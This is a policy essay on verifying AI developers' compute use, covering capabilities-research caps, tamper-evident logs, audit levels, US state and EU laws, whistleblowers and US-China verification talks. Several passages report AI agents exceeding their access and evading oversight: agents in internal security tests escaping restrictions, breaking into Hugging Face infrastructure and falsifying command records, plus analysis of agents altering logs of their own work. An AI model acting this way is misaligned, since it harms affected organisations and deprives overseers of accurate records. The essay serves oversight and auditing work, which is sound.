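Adding up the hours requires a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, because chips differ in speed. Suppose a company uses 100,000 new chips for research and 200,000 H100s for everything else. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the compute. If each counts as three, research takes 60%. Each ratio could be correct for a different kind of calculation, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities like this create loopholes in laws that depend on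 compute thresholds.

The company then decides which workloads count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The category covers experiments with new algorithms, producing training data, training stronger models, and the internal inference that supports this work. They propose that AI models and people sort the workloads together, and admit that the category is hard to define precisely. Another job in the sample log spent 12,400 hours running a program called evals.py with a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The file names don't show whether it was a safety test or a step towards a stronger model.

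Companies might publish the results every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe perhaps 30 projects that they hadn't labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If 10% of the compute in that category had gone to mislabelled capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45%. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they did so only half the time, the chance of detecting one in the 10% case would fall from 96% to 79%.

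### What a cap would change

Dean and Larsen give two sample disclosures, one from a company that isn't slowing down and one from a company that has moved compute out of capabilities research:

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
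| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute used for capabilities, including customer work that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20%. A company with a million H100-equivalents would have 200,000 for improving its models, down from 660,000, while the compute for its other customer work would grow to about 2.7 times as much.

A cap on the share of compute doesn't limit the amount used. If a company's total compute doubled every year, it would grow 3.3-fold in about 21 months, and 20% of it would then equal 66% of the original total. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period when AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing speed) by a year. They think a year is probably too short and want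 governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

Other rules would use the same records differently. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety research from its customers or from capabilities research. In one version, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that to 51%. The best tested rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one more percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. A cap on capabilities research would also be much harder to verify than a minimum for safety research. To show it met the minimum, a company only has to account for the part of its compute that went to safety, while an auditor checking the cap has to establish that none of the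 other 80% or more went to capabilities.

The AI Futures Project had earlier considered letting a company's pace depend on its assessed risk. Its *How to pace the US frontier* called a well-run version of that system ideal, but said a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with it because risk assessments are subjective. A percentage is less open to dispute, although someone still has to decide what counts toward it.

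### Lifland's argument for a compute inventory

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal needs a verified inventory of compute and a verified account of its use, even when the rule isn't stated in terms of compute. A company can break almost any such rule by misleading the auditor about visible workloads or by doing the forbidden work on hidden chips. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the visible compute is divided among uses as the company claims and that the company is using no other compute.

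One example is a rule that makes a company wait before its own researchers can use a new model. The rule restricts models, but enforcing it requires an auditor to know that no internal workload on any chip runs the new one. The auditor also has to separate internal from external use, because researchers might reach the model through a customer account or get similar help from a competitor's model. A rule that requires companies to monitor their AI agents has the same weakness, since a company could run agents unmonitored on hidden chips.

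*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates a cap on capabilities research as about as good as such a delay, or slightly better, and suggests combining them. A cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would have longer-lasting effects. The post describes the comparison as close and says its conclusion could change.

Lifland also objects to rules that only delay large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime, and when a regulator approved a run, the company could apply them all at once. Rivals might steal the unused methods first. Preventing this build-up means limiting ordinary experiments as well as the largest runs. Experiments can be far too small to show up in satellite images or power data, so a regulator would depend much more on complete logs.

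His argument is strongest for rules that forbid something everywhere or require a safeguard on every system, and much weaker for a duty to do one identifiable thing. Some laws, for example, already require companies to publish a safety policy, and anyone can check whether a company has done so without knowing how many chips it owns. Similarly, outsiders can repeat many of the tests run on a public model.

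Checking incident reports depends partly on compute records. A log of chip-hours would reveal few incidents, since 96,000 hours of training look the same whether or not someone stole the resulting weights. Employees, customers and victims are better sources, but an incident on unlogged chips would leave fewer records and probably have fewer witnesses. Even checking the safety policy may require compute records later. If a company promises to stop training when a model becomes too dangerous, a regulator can find the promise in the document, but needs to know what the chips are doing to confirm that the company kept it.

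Lifland's claim is about pacing, so it mostly doesn't cover these duties, and he says he has medium confidence in it. He also makes an exception for the extreme case of shutting the chips off, where there would be no allocation to check.

### Logs that nobody can change unnoticed

An audit of compute use depends on the log staying as the company first wrote it. A company that learns which entries an auditor will examine could otherwise correct them the night before. Chained fingerprints prevent this. The company computes a fingerprint for each new entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

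hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the function that produces fingerprints, and hᵢ is the fingerprint after entry i. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, which changes the fingerprint of every later entry. Deleting or inserting an entry also changes the later fingerprints.

Even with the chain, the company could rewrite entry 40 and recompute every fingerprint after it, so an outsider has to hold a copy of a later fingerprint. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to the auditor every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being caught. Sending copies to several holders who compare them also stops the company from keeping two logs and showing them to different people. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the entries if the company adds a random number to each entry so that nobody can test guesses about its contents.

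Arranging the fingerprints in a branching tree makes them easier to check. The auditor holds only the top one, which depends on all the others. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the company shows the entry and about 20 fingerprints along its path to the top.

These methods protect an entry from later changes once an outsider has its fingerprint, but they don't ensure that the entry is true. If an employee labels a capabilities experiment as safety research, the chain preserves the false label, and a job that nobody logged has no fingerprint. The chain still makes lying riskier, because the company has to commit to an account before it knows what it will be asked. An employee's testimony or an electricity bill may contradict that account a year later, when the company can no longer change the log to match.

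Taking the records from a source other than the company's own software would address part of the problem. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that gets its evidence mainly from network taps. These would expose many invented or missing entries, but they can't show why a researcher ran an experiment.

A further risk is that AI agents that do much of a company's research may alter the records of their own work. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026 in which agents escaped their restrictions during OpenAI's internal security tests and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators reported that some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show different actions from the ones they took.

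Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts at concealment and agents can't learn in advance what the auditor will examine. Under the earlier deterrence condition, if an auditor examines 10% of jobs and the evidence always survives, a violator must stand to lose more than nine times what it could gain to be deterred. If the evidence survives only half the time, the loss must be more than 19 times the gain. They also find that stronger auditing leads undeterred violators to hide their work better. A company should therefore keep the logging system outside its agents' control and send the fingerprints away quickly.

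### Measurements and judgments

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that it is possible to verify today or in the near future. That is more plausible for the amount than for every part of the allocation:

| Question | Evidence | Could it be technically verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does the company have? | Inspections, sales records, signed replies from chips | Yes, for known sites |
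| Does the log cover all their working hours? | Compute accounting, power sensors, network taps | Largely |
| Has anyone changed the log? | Chained fingerprints held by outsiders | Yes, from the moment they receive them |
| Did a chip serve customers with the stated model? | Recomputation or cryptographic proofs | Yes, in part |
| How many H100s is a newer chip worth? | Speed tests | The speeds are, but the choice of test is a judgment |
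| Did a project advance capabilities? | Code, results, interviews | No, this needs an expert |

To check that the logs are complete, an auditor compares the logged chip-hours with the total available. A million chips provide 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the logged workloads account for 312.5 million, the other 23.5 million, or 7%, should be idle time. Dean and Larsen's idle category covers spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that haven't started work. Without independent evidence, a company could easily hide an unlogged job in this category. Sensors on the power supply, like Kimpson's, could provide a cross-check. The calculation covers only known chips, and finding any others requires the inventories and searches that location checks also depend on.

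Sensors cannot show whether a project advanced capabilities. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, might help researchers both detect deception and train a stronger model. Dean and Larsen would count this work as capabilities research because their definition includes projects with both effects. That definition stops companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety research, but a cap based on it would also restrict some of the safety work that the cap's supporters want.

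Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified projects and about research on compute outside the company. They point out that both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A team near its limit has a reason to interpret the definition in its own favor, and a hundred teams could each do so without making a false statement. They suggest that companies state in each report that they did neither. Executives who sign such a statement would have a strong reason to investigate their own staff, especially if it is part of a financial filing, where a false statement brings liability.

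### The 6% estimate

Even so, Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to publish how it splits its compute gains little by lying, but a company that would prefer to spend 66% on capabilities has a strong reason to hide or relabel the excess under a 20% cap. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

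The 6% is a limit on how wrong a disclosure could be, not the probability that an auditor misses a false one. The summary doesn't say what the 6% is a percentage of, but the disclosures state shares of a company's total compute, so the most natural reading is six percentage points of that total. A company that reported 15% could then be using up to 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. If the 6% is instead a percentage of the reported figure, the true share could be at most 15.9%.

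A cap would still have a considerable effect with either margin, since even 21% is less than a third of the 66% in the sample without a slowdown. But both margins are too large to verify a limit on individual training runs. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, six percentage points is 60,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about five days at the speed assumed earlier. The narrower reading leaves 9,000 chips, which would need about a month. A regulator could use these disclosures to slow a company's research but would need other checks to prove that no forbidden run took place.

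### How much assurance an audit provides

The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* give an idea of how thorough the outsider's check would have to be. The costs are very uncertain estimates from January 2026:

| Level | Evidence about compute | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own statements | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed training, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
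| 2 | Records of the compute split, samples of logs | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic protection, continuous monitoring | Undisclosed major runs, most concealment | Corrupted monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, chip attestation, surprise inspections | Relatively small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

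Auditors at level 2 receive the records that a compute disclosure summarises, so they could compare the visible workloads with the published split, which is the first half of Lifland's task. They couldn't do the second half, because they assume at this level that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample are typical of the rest. Level 2 may be enough for a voluntary disclosure, but a cap needs at least level 3, where auditors can examine any system and use compute accounting to rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

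*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that level 3 audits might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon, and level 4 audits in late 2027. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay assumes a cap starting in January 2027, which is about the earliest a suitable audit could be ready. In the meantime, a company could begin publishing its split under a level 2 audit, which would give auditors practice before the incentive to cheat increased.

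Level 3 may satisfy a national regulator that can also question staff and prosecute false statements, but it wouldn't convince a party that expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat. Such a party needs level 4, which requires tests in which experts try to defeat the monitoring, and several audit teams with no shared dependencies. Even level 3 costs little compared with the chips. At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion, so a $5 million annual audit would add less than 0.02% a year. The auditors' need for access to secrets and the shortage of qualified people are bigger obstacles than the price.

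Auditors also need to examine the whole company, because an audit can reach a correct conclusion about the best-known model and still miss a riskier one that only employees use. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats gaps in a company's compute accounts as a warning sign in themselves. The company may be acting deceptively, or it may not fully know what its staff are doing.

### Who pays the auditor

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* compares future AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Companies usually pay the firms that audit them, with mixed results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing large debts. In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the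 auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

Those reforms reduced one conflict of interest but left the client paying for the audit. A contract can forbid fees that depend on the result, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's work if its report is harsh. AI auditors also depend on the company for access, which it could reduce at the next audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and for level 3 it requires someone other than the company to pay. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

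Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that kept to 10% would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier AI companies to audit. The firm could take on clients outside frontier AI, or regulators could accept a higher limit. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the companies they would examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. It also cites evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally.

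Financial auditors can ask a bank to confirm a client's balance without relying on the client's books. The 2020 collapse of the German payments company Wirecard showed how important this check is. Its auditor had approved its accounts for years, but €1.9 billion in them turned out not to exist. AI auditors would have to build an equivalent check for compute by obtaining records directly from chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. An approving report based only on the company's own figures might have that effect, because it would reassure outsiders without giving them much evidence that the figures were accurate.

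Auditors may need the company's help to read the evidence. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident. The AI agents involved had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments, too much for a small team to read. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyse them and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise its usage limits. It still had doubts about whether the AI had described the agents' behaviour accurately. Auditors who checked compute logs every two weeks would face the same problem each time. They could use models from another supplier and have people check a random sample of the AI's classifications, but someone would have to pay for the extra work.

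## Laws that rely on reports, records and whistleblowers

The main laws on advanced AI require much less evidence than a full audit of compute would. They require companies to document how they handle severe risks, disclose much of that documentation, and report serious accidents. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

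*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The paper uses "verify" loosely, since SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a data center, test a model or order an audit.

### What the three laws require

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and share information with regulators. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a "systemic risk". WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the extra duties for providers of these models, including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. According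 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can show compliance by following the code or by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

The two state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York adopted much of the same wording, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

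| Duty | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | What compliance rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Notify the Commission at 10²⁵ operations | No notice required; duties start above 10²⁶ | Large developers above 10²⁶ file a statement with the state | The company's estimate, backed in the EU by records |
| Safety framework | Given to the Commission | Published | Published | The company's statement, which outsiders can compare with its public conduct |
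| Model report | Given to the Commission | Published by the release date | Published by the release date | The company's statement |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The company's statement |
| Record-keeping | Technical documentation | Anything cut from published documents, for five years | Anything cut from published documents, for five years | Records a regulator may demand |
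| Outside evaluation | Normally required by the code | Company discloses how far it used outsiders | Company discloses how far it used outsiders | An independent check under the code; a statement in the two states |

Only the EU's code provides for an independent check. According to *LawAI Research Notes II*, the code's model report includes outside evaluations of the model and outside security reviews. The company usually chooses the evaluator, and the code allows exceptions, for example when it can't find a qualified one.

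Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier, stricter version of the act, with yearly independent audits and a duty to keep full safety records for the state. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators dropped the audits after months of heavy industry influence.

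Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor examines the company's internal controls and judges whether it has substantially complied with the law. The state receives the full report, and the public gets a redacted version. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies, warns that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". That would help the state, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely.

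California's proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also cover more companies and extend the state's rules to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

The EU has postponed a different part of its law, the duties for "high-risk" systems. The delay comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include formal assessments before a system goes on sale, some of them by outside bodies. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, a delay of 16 months, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of a year. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which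 the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

### Estimating whether a model passed 10²⁵ operations

Whether the extra EU duties apply depends on a number that the company calculates itself. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or once the provider expects it to. The notice must include the estimate and the method behind it.

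The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the average share of that speed the chips reach. If a company trains on 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed, the run passes 10²⁵ operations after 29 days.

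The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

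Even an honest company's estimate could fall on either side of the threshold, because the guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. A company could also lower its estimate dishonestly by changing the inputs. If the company in the hardware example reported a U of 35%, its estimate would fall to 8.8 × 10²⁴.

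The company also has to decide which computation to count. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and the computation used to write that data also counts under the guidelines. If the main run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and producing the data took 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. Omitting the second figure would keep the model under the threshold without falsifying any measurement of the main run.

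Outside researchers can rarely prove such an estimate wrong. The second formula needs the sizes of the model and its training data, which leading companies usually keep secret. Even published sizes can mislead for models like Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time. If Meta had trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the correct estimate would be about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who counted every weight would get 4.8 × 10²⁵ and wrongly accuse Meta of missing that the model had crossed the threshold.

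Suppliers have better evidence. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. At 1.4 kW per chip, the 29-day run would use about 9.7 million kWh of electricity, so a company that claimed to have used 3,000 chips would have trouble explaining its electricity bill. But bills don't show how much of the use was for training and how much was for other work on the same chips.

The Commission can demand the technical documentation and compare it with those outside records. Job logs and saved copies of the model would establish N and L, and a speed test would show whether the claimed U is plausible. The missing training data is harder to find. Investigators would need an employee who knew about the jobs that produced the data, or records linking those jobs to the model that used it.

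These statements and records are probably good enough for the threshold's purpose. A leading developer with 100,000 such chips passes 10²⁵ operations in three days, so a denial would have little credibility. The hard cases are smaller companies near the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee an exemption.

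California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. Revenue already meets that test fairly well because companies have audited accounts, but training compute doesn't yet.

### What a government can demand at home

A national regulator can make up for weak technical evidence with legal powers. It can order a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. It can demand records from the company's bank, cloud provider and electricity supplier. In a criminal case, a court can let investigators search offices and seize computers.

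These powers make a false record harder to maintain. A company that understated its training compute would have to keep its logs, emails and invoices consistent with the false figure, and every employee who knew the truth would risk prosecution by lying about it. A rival state can ask for the same documents but can't jail anyone for forging them, so it has more need for evidence that remains reliable even when everyone on the other side cooperates in the deception.

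The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a company gains $10 million by releasing a model without an assessment that its framework requires. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the company had nothing else to lose, the chance of detection would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, to deter it, under the earlier condition p > G / (G + L).

The AI Act allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, so breaking the rules to gain €10 million would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeded about 3%. The RAISE Act's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations is small for a company that earns billions. In practice, lawsuits and lost customers add to the cost of being caught under either law.

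### What regulators found and missed in 2026

Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the July 2026 break-in at the company five days before OpenAI realized that its own tests were responsible. A reporting deadline of 15 days or 72 hours would not have helped during those five days, because a company can't report an accident it doesn't know it caused.

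California law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, even after the company knew about it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the break-in below SB 53's threshold. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer can also qualify, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

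Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that EU law required OpenAI to report the incident, though it may not require reports of future incidents. Better sensors would not have changed the outcome under California law, because the gap was in the legal definition. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it later asked the state to strengthen the law.

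A watchdog group with no legal powers used public documents to identify another possible violation. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the group, the Midas Project, found no such tiers for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to evaluations under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

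If a company promises to assign a tier and doesn't, outsiders can easily tell, but a false tier would be much harder to detect because they would need the test results behind it. A company's duty to follow its published framework also depends on what it chose to promise, so a vague framework is harder to violate than a detailed one.

Regulators have started to use their stronger powers. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta could open it even though the state considered the incident too minor to require a report under SB 53.

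The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a special AI law either, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

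Neither investigation had produced public findings by early December. So far, they show that domestic governments can demand evidence once they know about an incident, which a rival state could not do. But both began after incidents had become public, so they don't show that a regulator would discover a secret training run or an accident that left no victim to complain.

### What whistleblowers can reveal

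Employees can report some of what records leave out, such as a manager's instruction to label a job as safety research, which a chip log can't show. They may also know that the company ran a test five times and published only the best result, or that it has chips that aren't listed in any register. This evidence doesn't depend on the company's sensors or records, so it can expose a false record that would pass an audit.

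How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation. If 20 employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If only four know, the chance falls to 19%. The real chance may be lower, because employees who fear the same employer or own shares in it tend to stay silent together. As AI agents take over more of the research, there may also be fewer employees who would notice a violation.

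Legal protection is meant to raise that 5%. SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on what they did about a report.

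The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who prepares training data and notices that the compute estimate is too low probably doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation, but it helps less when the conduct is legal, even if the danger is serious. Neither law gives an employee a clear right to take the evidence to a newspaper.

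The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on general labor law. The EU's broader Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

A report from an employee is rarely enough by itself, because the employee may be mistaken, have a grudge or know only part of the project. It is mainly useful for helping investigators decide which documents to demand, so whistleblowing works best alongside a regulator with subpoena power. Employees who report anonymously may still be identified if only a few people had access to the information. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports employees make under SB 53, which should give the first indication of how often employees use the law.

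### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law like these. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although the state bills show an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory framework set out by President Trump. An executive order from June 2026 uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The test measures what a model can do, so the order could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

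Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body paid for by the leading developers. It would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI testing effort in 2023, objects that this would let the institutions being examined do the measuring. He wants the government to publish its own tests, place evaluators alongside the teams building the models, and buy only systems that come with test evidence.

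Taylor compares open testing with cryptography, where experts trust public methods because anyone can examine them. The comparison applies better to a test's method than to its questions, which would still have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train models on them.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would also use outside evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that these evaluators would not need a license. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

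The burden of proof in such a bill affects how much evidence a regulator needs. Under a rule that requires approval before release, a company with incomplete test records would have to wait. If the government must instead prove an imminent danger, incomplete records help the company, because officials have less evidence to show the court. A bill that puts the burden on the government would therefore need strong duties to keep records and cooperate with evaluators, and a way to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators.

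Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

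Each of those three conditions has to be drafted differently. To make a compute limit verifiable, a law has to define which operations count and give someone access to measurements that the company doesn't control. A reporting duty has to define "incident" broadly enough to have covered the Hugging Face break-in. An auditable safety framework needs promises specific enough that an outsider can tell when the company has broken one, and SB 53 mostly lets the company decide how specific its promises are.

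## Designs for a US–China agreement

Neither the United States nor China can subpoena companies in the other country, so an agreement between them would have to rely on checks that each government lets the other carry out. Researchers have published detailed designs for such checks, but the two governments have so far agreed to little more than holding talks.

### Official talks in 2026

China announced a dialogue on AI safety after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok,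 2026) describes a proposal from the same month for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Each side promises to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

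On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after a further summit in Shenzhen, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

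Most of these commitments don't need verification because they don't limit what either country may do. The incident channel depends entirely on trust, because if one government keeps quiet about an accident, the other may never know about it. The channel could still be useful when both governments want to prevent a misunderstanding. The promise about military decisions does limit what they may do, but nobody has yet proposed a way to check it.

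Some people want the talks to prepare for stricter limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such measures would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. There is interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong favours cryptographic evidence, which outsiders can check, over records that only the developer holds.

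### Five designs

Baker and colleagues explain how to check compliance with almost any rule on large-scale AI work and leave the choice of rule to negotiators. Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford, begin with possible agreements and ask which of them states could verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works through three example policy goals. Many of the ideal technical checks don't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often take their place.

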